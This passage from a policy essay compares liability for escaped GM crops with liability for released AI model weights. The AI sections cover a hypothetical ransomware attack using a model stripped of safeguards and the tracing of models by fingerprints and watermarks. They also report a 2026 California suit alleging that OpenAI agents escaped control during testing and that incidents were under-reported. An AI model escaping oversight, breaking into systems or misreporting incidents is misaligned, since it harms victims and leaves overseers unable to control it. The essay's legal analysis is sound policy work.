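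Syngenta cited *Hoffman*, but Lungstrum declined to follow it. He pointed out that Syngenta had made promises to the maize industry, while the Canadian farmers had not alleged any similar promises. He also thought a company could have a duty to sell a crop carefully without having a duty to keep it off the market. The two cases are therefore easier to reconcile than their results suggest, but a Canadian farmer with the same losses would still find it much harder to recover them.

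American farmers whose neighbours grow GM crops have had little success in getting compensation either. Redick found no recorded case in which pollen from a US-approved GM crop had led to compensation. This is partly because measured losses are small, at least among organic farmers. But American farmers who want to avoid GM material are also expected to protect themselves, for instance by leaving a strip of land unplanted. They bear that cost every year, whether or not any pollen arrives, and it does not appear in any settlement.

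Some farmers have tried to prevent contamination by suing the government. In *Monsanto v Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), growers of ordinary alfalfa challenged the approval of a glyphosate-tolerant variety. The US Supreme Court accepted that they could sue over the risk of gene flow, but lifted a nationwide ban on planting the GM crop. USDA then completed a fuller environmental study and approved the alfalfa again without restrictions, so the growers had delayed the crop but received no compensation.

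### Can a company sue a farmer for contamination?

*Monsanto Canada v Schmeiser* was about what the Canadian farmer Percy Schmeiser did after he found Monsanto's canola in his field. Many people wrongly believe that Monsanto sued him because the canola had blown there, and that it won damages from him.

In 1997 Schmeiser sprayed glyphosate on canola near a road and saw many plants survive. He kept seed from the area and sowed about 1,000 acres (400 hectares) with it the next year. In tests, 95 to 98 percent of the resulting crop was glyphosate-tolerant. In 2004 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled five to four that he had infringed Monsanto's patent by saving and planting seed that he knew, or should have known, was tolerant. The court did not decide how the first tolerant plants had arrived, nor did it hold that a farmer infringes a patent when pollen or seed blows in unnoticed.

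Schmeiser also owed Monsanto no money. He had sold the crop as ordinary canola and had not used glyphosate on it, so the court found that he had made no extra profit from the invention. Monsanto's canola later turned up on his land again, and in 2008 the company paid him C$660 for removing it.

The ruling still gives farmers some reason to worry. A farmer who discovers a patented gene in saved seed may have to stop using that seed, even if the gene came from a neighbour. Robaey notes that contamination can make someone an owner of seed without their knowledge or consent, and that many people see the outcome of disputes over contamination as unjust.

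In 2011 a group led by the Organic Seed Growers and Trade Association (OSGATA) asked an American court to declare that Monsanto could not sue its members over accidental contamination. The courts dismissed *OSGATA v Monsanto* because Monsanto had not threatened to sue the farmers. But in 2013 the appeal court ruled that Monsanto was bound by its assurance that it would not sue growers over traces of about 1 percent, which gave the farmers much of the protection they wanted, at least for low levels of contamination.

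### Fines and clean-up bills

Regulators' fines have been small compared with the cost of an escape.

| Crop | Federal fines | Other costs to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| ProdiGene's drug-making maize | $250,000 | $3 million to $3.5 million, mostly for clean-up |
| Glyphosate-tolerant bentgrass | $500,000 | Reportedly $250,000 a year for clean-up |
| Bt10 maize | $1.875 million | Undisclosed |
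| LL601 rice | None | Over $1.2 billion in settlements |

The bentgrass fine, which Scotts agreed to pay in 2007, was the maximum under the Plant Protection Act. It equalled about two years of clean-up costs, and the grass has survived much longer than that. In the rice case, USDA could not establish how LL601 had reached commercial seed and took no action against Bayer. The juries in the civil trials still found Bayer negligent.

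ProdiGene's case shows that a regulator can achieve more by making a company pay for the clean-up than by fining it. But this works only if the company can afford the bill and the clean-up can be finished. A company can burn a truckload of soybeans in a day, but the agreement with Scotts let it stop paying while its escaped grass was still growing.

### Compensation without proof of carelessness

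Germany makes it easier for neighbours to claim compensation. Under rules in force since 2005, a farmer who grows a GM crop is liable if its genes prevent a neighbour from selling a harvest as organic or GM-free, even if the farmer followed every rule. If the genes could have come from several farms and nobody can tell which, each of them can be liable for the whole loss. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld these rules in 2010.

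This is called strict liability, and it would probably have helped farmers in Marsh's position. It also puts the cost on the individual farmer who grew the GM crop instead of the company that designed it. German farmers have planted almost no GM crops since the government banned the main one, an insect-resistant maize, in 2009. We therefore can't tell how well the rules would work where GM crops are common, or how many farmers they would discourage.

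Denmark set up a compensation fund under a 2004 law. GM farmers were to pay 100 kroner (about €13) per hectare each year, and the fund would compensate neighbours whose harvest contained more than 0.9 percent GM material. Neighbours would not need to identify the source or prove carelessness. But the fund covered only the price difference between GM and non-GM produce, and Marsh would have got nothing because his harvest contained no GM material. Danish farmers have not grown GM crops commercially, so there have been no fees to collect and no losses to compensate.

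A levy also spreads a large loss over many years. A levy of 100 kroner a hectare on a million hectares of GM crops would raise about €13 million a year. At that rate, a loss on the scale of LL601 would take several decades to cover, so such a fund suits disputes between neighbours better than the collapse of an export market.

In 2011 and 2012, a US Department of Agriculture advisory committee discussed compensation for organic and other non-GM farmers. Redick thinks the department has little or no legal power to create a compensation fund.

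### Does liability deter escapes?

A company that expects to pay for an escape has a reason to prevent it. Suppose a crop has a 1 percent chance of escaping and closing a market worth $1 billion, and the company would have to pay half of the loss. Its expected payment is

0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000,000,000 = $5 million

The expected loss to everyone is $10 million. A $7 million precaution that prevents the escape would therefore be worthwhile for the country but not for the company. A $3 million one would be worthwhile for both.

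Some evidence suggests that companies do respond this way. Redick describes 1998 negotiations in which the American Soybean Association persuaded Aventis's lawyer that selling a GM soybean without European approval could expose the company to claims. The soybean industry then developed an 11-point plan for keeping such crops out of exports, with separate storage and outside inspectors. DuPont later used the plan for a soybean with altered oil. In 2007, the year after LL601 came to light, the industry's main trade association adopted a policy that companies should get approval in major export markets before selling a new crop.

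Syngenta's Viptera maize is a strong counterexample. Syngenta belonged to the association and knew about StarLink and the rice lawsuits when it started selling Viptera in 2010. In 2011 Bunge, a large grain trader, refused to accept Viptera because of the risk to Chinese sales, and Syngenta sued Bunge. Syngenta then released a second maize, Duracade, for planting in 2014, when China was already rejecting shipments. Redick suggests that Syngenta was confident partly because an earlier GM maize had disrupted sales to Europe from 2005 to 2009 without leading to any class action.

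LL601 is a poor test of deterrence, although people often mention it alongside StarLink. The developer stopped working on the rice in 2001, before any court had ruled on StarLink, so the large payments came too late to influence how anyone handled the rice. Counts of later incidents are also inconclusive, because they depend so much on how hard people look.

Even where liability changed what companies did, it mostly encouraged them to protect markets. Getting a crop approved abroad is an effective way to avoid claims for lost exports, but it doesn't stop a gene from spreading. Some of the strictest containment measures came from regulators. After ProdiGene's failures, USDA required drug-making crops to be grown at least a mile from food crops, with their own machinery and at least seven inspections.

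Liability can also discourage companies from looking for escapes. Importers reject a shipment only when someone detects the gene, so a good test may turn a harmless trace into an expensive lawsuit for the developer. Robaey argues that owners of GM seed have a moral responsibility to find out where it goes, and can be to blame for ignorance they could reasonably have avoided. Courts have rarely had to consider whether owners should have looked, because a lawsuit begins only after someone has found an escape.

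### Damage to plants that nobody owns

Companies have the least incentive to prevent an escape when the harm is ecological, because a wild population of cotton or bentgrass has no market price and usually no owner who can claim lost income. If a company expects to pay none of the loss, greater damage doesn't give it more financial reason to prevent the escape. Scotts paid to remove its grass because of its dealings with USDA, and no court ordered it to compensate anyone for changes to the riverbanks. No developer has paid Mexican farmers for transgenes in their landraces.

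The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, an international treaty adopted in 2010 and in force since 2018, covers significant, measurable harm to biodiversity from modified organisms that have crossed a border. Member countries must be able to order whoever controls the organism to limit the damage and repair it. If whoever is responsible fails to act, the government can do the work and recover the cost. The treaty leaves lawsuits over private losses to each country's own law.

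No government is publicly known to have used these powers. The treaty applies only to shipments that began after it took effect in the importing country, so it came too late for StarLink, LL601 and the transgenes found in Mexican maize in the early 2000s. It would not have covered the Oregon bentgrass either, because the grass never crossed a national border. The United States has not joined the treaty and cannot until it joins the two older agreements on which the treaty depends.

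## Would liability reach the developer of a released model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights would probably not be held liable for most of the damage that strangers do with altered copies. Farmers could sue seed companies because laboratories matched the stray gene to one firm, and because the people who spread it were mostly growing and trading grain as usual. A criminal who uses a downloaded model often leaves no evidence of which model it was, and the developer can use the crime as a defence.

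### A hospital in Hamburg

Suppose a company in California publishes a model's weights. An anonymous user removes the safeguards, trains the model further on hacking and posts the result. A criminal the police never find uses that version to lock a Hamburg hospital's computers. A delayed operation leaves a patient with a permanent injury, the hospital spends €4 million restoring its systems, and its suppliers lose €6 million in sales.

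The patient could sue in Germany, where the harm happened, or in California. Both places impose a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people, including strangers as well as customers. The developer would reply that publishing a useful tool isn't careless. Its argument would be stronger than Syngenta's was over Viptera maize, because most people who download a model do no harm.

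Causation is harder to prove. In 2020 a ransomware attack disrupted the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman died after her ambulance had to go to another city. Prosecutors dropped their homicide inquiry because they couldn't show that the delay had killed her. The Hamburg patient would have to prove that the attack caused the harm and that the attack would have failed without this model.

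Suppose criminals succeed in 15 percent of such attacks with other tools and in 20 percent with the altered model. In 1,000 attacks, the model adds 50 successes to the 150 that would have happened anyway. The chance that the model made the difference in any one successful attack is

1 − 0.15 / 0.20 = 25 percent

American civil courts generally require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, so a victim with only this evidence wins if the model more than doubled the criminal's chance of success. Here all 200 victims would lose, although the release harmed 50 of them. The more good open models there are, the easier it is for each developer to argue that the criminal would have used another. Bayer could not make a similar argument, because LL601 could only have come from its rice.

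The patient would do better on foreseeability. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, describes an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 that one of his students installed on a laptop in 15 minutes. Harris, a former Meta employee, wanted developers to be liable for misuse they could reasonably foresee. Some developers have since described the danger themselves. Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which warns that one malicious modification can put an unsafe model in many people's hands. A lawyer could quote that warning against any company that published a powerful model without testing how easily someone could alter it.

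Courts often treat a deliberate crime as a new cause that relieves earlier parties of liability. American courts make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless, as when a security firm leaves a door unlocked. The patient would argue that releasing a model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards was careless in the same way. The developer would point out that two strangers had to misuse the model before anyone was hurt. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes others commit with their guns, but it has passed no such law for AI developers.

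The suppliers' claims would probably fail whatever the court decided about the crime, because the suppliers lost only money. German negligence law generally covers harm to health and property but not lost sales. In 2019, California's Supreme Court similarly rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The outcome of the hospital's claim is less certain and may depend on whether a court treats locked or deleted data as damaged property.

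Finally, the developer must be able to pay. California courts generally enforce foreign judgments that award compensation, so a large company could not ignore a German court. A small one might have no assets to collect. Suppose a developer owns €50,000 and its release has a 1 percent chance of causing €10 million of damage. The expected damage is €100,000, but the developer can expect to pay at most €500. It would therefore lose money by spending €1,000 on a precaution that prevented the damage, even though the public would benefit far more than that.

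### Which model did it?

A test for LL601's distinctive DNA let rice growers name Bayer as the defendant, although nobody worked out how the rice got into commercial seed. A model can also be identified from its weights or, less reliably, from the text it generates.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two sets of weights began training from separate random starting points. The tests correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models. The basic test gives an exact probability of a false match only under certain assumptions about how developers trained the models. A more robust version works even if someone has deliberately disguised the weights, but it gives no exact probability. The results would be strong evidence if the police seized the criminal's computer, or if a worm had left its weights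 on the machines it took over.

More often, an investigator can only query a model on someone else's server. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena test whether one model derives from another by comparing their answers. They tested over 600 models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. Their method missed 10 to 20 percent of the derived models, and 5 to 10 percent of the models it labelled as derived were not.

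The share of false matches would be much higher in a wide search. Suppose a test catches 85 percent of derived models and wrongly flags 5 percent of unrelated ones. If 20 of 1,000 suspect models derive from the developer's model, the test would flag 17 of them, along with 49 unrelated models. That is good enough for choosing which models to examine further, but much too weak to decide a lawsuit.

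A developer can also add an identifying mark to a model before release. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained 11 models to give a set reply to a secret phrase. The mark survived some kinds of light retraining. It was designed for owners who want to enforce a licence, but a developer that feared lawsuits would have good reason to leave it out unless the law required it.

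Other watermarks mark the text that a model produces. In a common method, software sorts the possible next tokens into a "green" and a "red" half at each step, using a secret key, and nudges the model towards green. Ordinary text of *T* tokens should contain about *T*/2 green ones. If *g* of them are green, the evidence for a watermark is

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T* / 2)

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is 5.7, and chance would produce such a result less than once in ten million texts. If 14 of 20 are green, the same proportion, chance would produce it about 6 percent of the time. A hacker may leave only a few short commands, and when a command has to be exactly right, the model has little freedom to choose green tokens.

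Published weights create a further problem, because whoever runs the model can switch off the watermarking software. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained models to produce the watermark without that software, but the models stopped producing it after further training on ordinary text. The Hamburg model had also been trained further, so its watermark would probably have been lost too.

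Even a perfect match would only link an altered model to its original, without identifying who altered it or who carried out the attack. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that developers of open weights cannot trace particular cases of misuse to a source.

### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, would help some victims. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

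EU member states must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so it probably falls under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts a small model would normally be exempt. But a company can act commercially while charging nothing, for instance by giving away a model to win customers for its paid services. Some open-weight licences restrict use so much that the model may not count as open source. The limits of the exemption will remain uncertain until courts have decided some cases.

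In the Hamburg case, the anonymous user who substantially changed the model and reposted it could also count as a manufacturer, if they acted commercially. The original developer could then argue that the model had no defect when it was released. The patient would reply that safeguards anyone can remove in an afternoon are a defect. If the patient won that argument, the criminal's part in the injury would not reduce what the developer owed.

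| Claimant in the Hamburg case | Claim for negligence | Claim under the revised directive |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with an injury | Possible, but causation is hard to prove | Possible, if the developer acted commercially and the model was defective |
| Hospital with €4 million in repairs | Uncertain | None, because only natural persons can claim |
| Suppliers with €6 million in lost sales | Probably none | None |

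Most claims under the directive also expire ten years after the product reached the market. Weights remain usable for longer than that, so someone harmed in the eleventh year would usually have no claim under it.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did, and order the company to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. The hospital therefore has to rely on ordinary German law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for EU rules after the recent incidents with AI agents, and interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about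 the gaps the withdrawal left.

### American law and the bills in Congress

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most claims depend on state law. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, and its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A ruling on strict liability would be useful to later claimants, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so the case won't settle who is liable for a released model that someone else has altered.

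Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, which would be the main obstacles to liability in the Hamburg case.

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing law covers agents that act against their developers' wishes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill this gap. Senators Chris Murphy and Josh Hawley, who was one of the two senators who criticised the LLaMA release in 2023, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’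 actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act goes further. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*), and a discussion draft followed. As of 4 December, Maloy was the Act's only Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it would leave stronger state laws in place.

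The word "unintended" could exclude some harms from open-weight models. An agent that breaks into a company's servers when its user asked for something else has clearly done something unintended, but the Hamburg model did exactly what the criminal wanted. The strongest liability proposal in Congress might not help the patient unless the final text also covers actions that the developer did not intend.

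### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The case tests whether a developer is liable for what its agents do without instructions.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but told the state there had been more than 80 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged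 cybersecurity failures*). No court has ruled on any of these claims.

According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable.

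The state is relying on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, so it doesn't have to prove that OpenAI owed a duty of care to each victim. Public nuisance is an uncertain basis, since the judge in the LL601 case dismissed the rice farmers' public nuisance claim. The state wants court orders, the return of money and profits that OpenAI obtained improperly, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, but not ordinary damages.

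The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack instead, the total would be $3.5 million. Counting every customer who read a misleading statement could produce a far larger sum. The first two figures would be tiny compared with the $750 million that Bayer offered rice growers, so the court orders could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

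If California won, we would learn less about published weights. OpenAI ran these agents on its own systems, and no outsider modified them or used them to commit a crime. OpenAI can also comply with an order to isolate its tests better, whereas no developer could stop strangers from running copies of a model whose weights it has published.

The complaint also argues that businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments. American farmers who want to avoid GM pollen have borne similar costs for decades, usually without compensation.

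### Strict liability, insurance and funds

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance. It also proposes punitive damages in smaller cases, because some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for.

Under strict liability, the Hamburg patient would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but would still have to prove which model the criminal used and that the attack would have failed without it. Under Germany's rule for GM crops, any farm that might be the source can owe the whole loss. Applied to AI, that rule could bankrupt a small developer for an attack that used someone else's model.

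Compulsory insurance would make sure there was money to collect. For a release with a 1 percent chance of causing €10 million of damage, the premium would have to be at least €100,000. For a small speech model with a one in a million chance of causing the same damage, the expected loss is €10, and the insurer's paperwork would cost more than that. But insurers have no long record of losses from which to estimate either chance, so they might charge everyone a high premium or refuse cover.

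Many supporters of open models object that such costs would end publication by small developers. Unlike a company that sells access, a university that gives its weights away has no customers to whom it can pass on a premium. Tse and colleagues list benefits that would be lost, including outside safety research, models for neglected languages, and competition with a few rich companies. The people who benefit pay the developer nothing, so a rule that charged the developer for all the harm would discourage some releases that do more good than harm.

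The history of GM crops gives this objection some support, but it doesn't show that liability alone drove small developers out. A few large companies dominate the business because bringing a new trait to market takes so much time and money, but most of that goes to development and approval. Germany has strict liability and almost no GM crops, but it also banned its main GM crop.

Other cases support stronger liability. Steve Marsh, the Australian organic farmer, bore his own loss because he could not show that his neighbour had done anything wrong. After LL601, the American seed industry promised to seek approval abroad before selling new crops, although Syngenta's conduct over Viptera shows how weak that promise was.

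A compensation fund could pay the Hamburg patient without anyone having to trace the model. If 20 large developers each contributed €1 million a year, the fund could cover two attacks of that size annually. However, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. The Oregon bentgrass is the best argument for having a fund as well as liability, because Scotts's duty to pay for control ended in 2018 with the grass still growing, and a fund could have kept paying.

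The objection about small developers is much weaker if strict liability and insurance apply only to the most capable models. Harris, who otherwise opposed exemptions for open models, also favoured thresholds, and in 2023 he suggested that either a training cost above $100,000 or more than 10 billion parameters could be enough to classify a model as higher risk. Those limits would now cover many modest models, including the smaller version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI says people can retrain on consumer hardware. A threshold based on what a model can do would spare more small developers, provided that someone tests the model with its safeguards removed before release.

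## Did precautionary regimes limit the spread of transgenes?

Strict rules kept GM crops out of nearly all European fields, while bans in Brazil and India failed because farmers wanted the seed and could get it from unofficial sellers. No country with strict rules has kept out every transgene. The evidence that strict rules prevented serious harm is weak, mainly because researchers have found little serious ecological harm where the rules are looser.

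### Four measures of success

"Limited spread" can mean that farmers planted a smaller area, less unauthorised material got into food and seed, fewer feral or wild plants acquired a transgene, or less harm followed. A regime can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, Swiss farmers grow no GM crops commercially, yet GM rapeseed (canola) has grown wild beside the Rhine in Basel.

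We also have to ask what would have happened without the rules. Finland has almost no GM maize, but it grows so little maize of any kind that this would probably be true without the rules too.

### The European system

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops, although no law imposed this moratorium. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products, and several others also held back. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay. By then the EU had passed the rules and started approving crops again.

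Under these rules, a company applies for each event separately and states whether it wants to import the crop or have farmers grow it. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, and national governments vote on the result. They often fail to reach the required majority for or against, and the European Commission then decides. The European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize DP51291* (2025) concerns one such decision, in which the Commission authorised products from a new GM maize in September 2025.

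The EU has approved far more GM crops for import than for cultivation. By December 2022 its register listed 90 authorisations of GM crops for food, including 41 for maize and 26 for soybeans (Waiblinger, Eichner and colleagues, 2023, *GMO analysis results from official food control laboratories in Germany*). EU farmers may grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810.

The 0.9 percent labelling threshold does little to contain an approved transgene. It applies to each ingredient separately. A 25-tonne lorryload of maize could contain up to 225 kilograms of stray approved GM maize without needing a label. At 0.3 grams a kernel, that is about 750,000 kernels, many of which could still germinate.

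The rules for seed are stricter. The EU has set no tolerance threshold for stray GM material in seed, so a trace of GM material not approved for cultivation can keep out a whole consignment. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, describes the effect on Spain, which bought more than 99 percent of its imported maize seed from France in 2024.

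Since 2015 a member country has also been able to ban the cultivation of an approved crop without presenting new evidence of risk. Seventeen countries used this opt-out, as did regions of Belgium and the United Kingdom. But farmers in most of those places had not been growing GM crops anyway, so the opt-outs had little effect on what was planted.

### Europe and the United States

American farmers planted 75.4 million hectares of GM crops in 2024, according to AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025). AgriBusiness Global reports that the area fell 0.2 percent in 2025, which leaves about 75.2 million. ISAAA (2026), which promotes GM crops, reports 79.9 million for 2024.

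Spain planted almost 70,000 hectares in 2025, and Guerrero puts Spain's share of the EU total at about 95 percent. The EU total was therefore about 74,000 hectares, and the American area was roughly 1,000 times larger.

Some of that difference comes from what farmers grow. Soybeans, maize, cotton and canola made up about 99 percent of the world's GM area in 2024, by Plantae's figures, while European farmers grow a lot of wheat and barley. The EU's grain maize, rapeseed, soybeans and sugar beet cover roughly 17 million hectares. If farmers there used GM seed as widely as Americans do, they would plant about 16 million hectares of it, or about a fifth of the American area. Crop choice could therefore explain a factor of about five, and rules, markets and pests would have to explain the remaining factor of more than 200.

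Two sudden changes in the law are good evidence that the rules affected what farmers planted. French farmers grew about 22,000 hectares of MON810 maize in 2007. The government banned it early the next year, and legal planting stopped even though the pest it targets was still present. Romanian farmers grew more than 100,000 hectares of herbicide-tolerant soybeans in 2006, but had to give up the crop when Romania joined the EU in January 2007, because the EU had not approved it for cultivation. Romania's climate and consumer tastes changed little over that winter, so they probably don't explain the change.

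Spain is better evidence for the other explanations, because planting there fell while the crop remained legal. Noisette (2022), in *Europe*, reports that farmers in four EU countries planted 136,338 hectares of MON810 in 2016. By 2023 Spain and Portugal, the only two countries left, had less than 50,000 hectares between them, according to Noisette (2024), in *Les cultures transgéniques en voie de disparition dans l'UE*. Spain's area recovered to 69,149 hectares in 2024, as Inf'OGM (2024) reported. (Inf'OGM, a French news service on GM crops, calls this a rise of 4 percent, but the two figures imply at least 38 percent.)

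Guerrero gives several reasons for the limited planting in Spain. MON810 protects maize from the corn borer, a caterpillar that is a serious pest mainly in the Ebro valley, so farmers elsewhere have little use for it. Drought reduced the total area planted with maize. Seed companies have less reason to keep supplying seed with an old GM trait to a small market. Food manufacturers also pay more for ordinary maize because they want to avoid a GM label. Guerrero lists nine countries that did not opt out of cultivation, but farmers in seven of them grow no GM crops.

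In a survey of 20 countries cited in *Rethinking progress* (Bekele-Alemu, Dessalegn-Hora and colleagues, 2025), a median of 48 percent of people thought GM food unsafe and 13 percent thought it safe. The paper also reports that concern about GM food in Europe fell from 63 percent in 2005 to 27 percent in 2019. If shoppers' fears were the main constraint, we might have expected planting to grow over that period. Demand and regulation are hard to separate, though, because compulsory labels make it easy for shoppers to avoid GM food and for supermarkets to refuse to stock it.

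The labels apply to feed but not to meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate it. Spain alone imports nearly six million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, almost all of it GM. Europe therefore still uses GM crops, but it has moved much of the cultivation its food depends on to other continents.

European rules have also discouraged planting elsewhere. Monsanto gave up its glyphosate-tolerant wheat in 2004 partly because American and Canadian growers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Comparing planted areas inside and outside the EU may therefore understate the rules' effect.

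### Traces in German food

German state laboratories test food for GM material every year. Waiblinger and colleagues compiled the results for 2017 to 2021. The laboratories found GM material in 1,077 of 15,145 samples (7.1 percent) and unauthorised events in 43 (about one in 350).

| Main crops tested | Samples | With GM material | With unauthorised events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean | 5,424 | 17.3% | 0 |
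| Maize | 3,374 | 1.6% | 0 |
| Rice | 2,746 | 2 samples | 2 |
| Papaya | 1,015 | 37 samples | 37 |
| Canola | 995 | 5 samples | 0 |
| Linseed | 678 | 4 samples | 4 |

Only 0.7 percent of soybean samples contained more than a trace (0.1 percent) of GM soybean, and about one in 1,000 exceeded the labelling threshold. The amounts also fell over time. Before 2011, one in 20 soybean-based sports foods could contain about 0.5 percent GM soybean or more. From 2018, the equivalent figure was below 0.1 percent for every type of soybean product. Waiblinger and colleagues suggest that food companies increasingly buy from countries that grow no GM crops.

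Strict buying rules reduced traces of GM soybean but didn't remove them. Laboratories found GM soybean in about 27 percent of conventional soybean products, 8.9 percent of products labeled "without genetic engineering", and 6.1 percent of organic products. No organic sample contained more than 0.1 percent.

The linseed samples contained Triffid, the recalled Canadian flax, at least six years after its last entry in *The GM Contamination Register*.

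These results are good evidence that European shops sell little unauthorised GM food, but they don't establish an exact rate. Laboratories choose foods they suspect, which raises the share of positive results, and they can miss an event they have no test for. The pandemic also reduced the number of samples in 2020 and 2021.

### Rapeseed at the ports

In 2011 and 2012, Swiss researchers found GM rapeseed at 4 of 79 railway stations and ports, as *Contamination of imported kernels by unapproved genome-edited varieties poses a major challenge* reports. Switzerland did not allow GM rapeseed to be grown or imported, although it tolerated up to 0.5 percent of certain GM events in shipments of ordinary rapeseed.

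Schulze, Frauenknecht and colleagues then studied the two worst sites, both in Basel (*Unexpected Diversity of Feral Genetically Modified Oilseed Rape*, 2014). They visited about once a month from April to autumn 2013 and tested leaves from the rapeseed they found.

| Site | Rapeseed plants tested | Glyphosate-tolerant | Glufosinate-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhine port | 2,291 | 106 | 22 |
| St. Johann freight station | 279 | 64 | 0 |

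Most of the GM plants in the port grew where ships unload, which suggests they came from spilled cargo. But the port's operating companies had imported almost no rapeseed in 2012 or 2013. Schulze and colleagues suspect the seeds arrived in Canadian wheat, because nearly all Canadian rapeseed is GM and Canadian farmers often grow cereals in the same fields the year after rapeseed. Switzerland bought 247,000 tonnes of Canadian wheat from 2010 to 2012 and did not routinely test wheat for GM material.

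Even a very small impurity would be enough. Suppose rapeseed made up 0.01 percent of that wheat by weight. The shipments would then have contained about 25 tonnes of rapeseed, or about six billion seeds at 4 milligrams each. If one seed in a million fell by the tracks and grew, there would be about 6,000 plants.

Some of the plants may also have been reproducing. No seed cargo had passed through the St. Johann station since about 2009, yet GM plants were still growing there four years later. They could have grown from buried seed, seed dropped by earlier GM plants, or both. Railway workers favoured the glyphosate-tolerant plants by spraying the tracks with glyphosate, the only weedkiller Switzerland allowed there.

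In the port, two of 48 seed samples from ordinary rapeseed contained the gene for glyphosate tolerance, so GM plants had pollinated their neighbours. The researchers found no transgene in any related wild species. They thought hand-weeding could clear the station, but the port would also need better control of cargo and spills.

In Japan, which imports GM rapeseed but does not grow it commercially, researchers reported herbicide-tolerant plants at five ports and along roads in 2005. Some plants in western Japan tolerated both glyphosate and glufosinate. No company sold such a variety, so two kinds of GM rapeseed had probably crossed. On Route 51, where the count of GM plants fell from 2005 to 2007, GM plants made up between 0.2 and 1.8 percent of all rapeseed plants in each year, based on counts by Sohn and colleagues.

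These populations are much smaller than those in North Dakota. In 2010 American researchers found a GM plant at 231 of 634 roadside stops there, or 36 percent, compared with 5 percent of the Swiss sites. The Swiss team searched ports and railway stations, where spills are most likely, so the real difference is probably larger. Keeping GM rapeseed out of the fields seems to have greatly reduced the feral populations, even though imports sustained some of them.

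GM plants can also persist after a field trial ends. *Long-Term Monitoring of Field Trial Sites with Genetically Modified Oilseed Rape* describes trial sites in eastern Germany where GM rapeseed persisted for 15 years without spreading beyond them.

### The Cartagena Protocol

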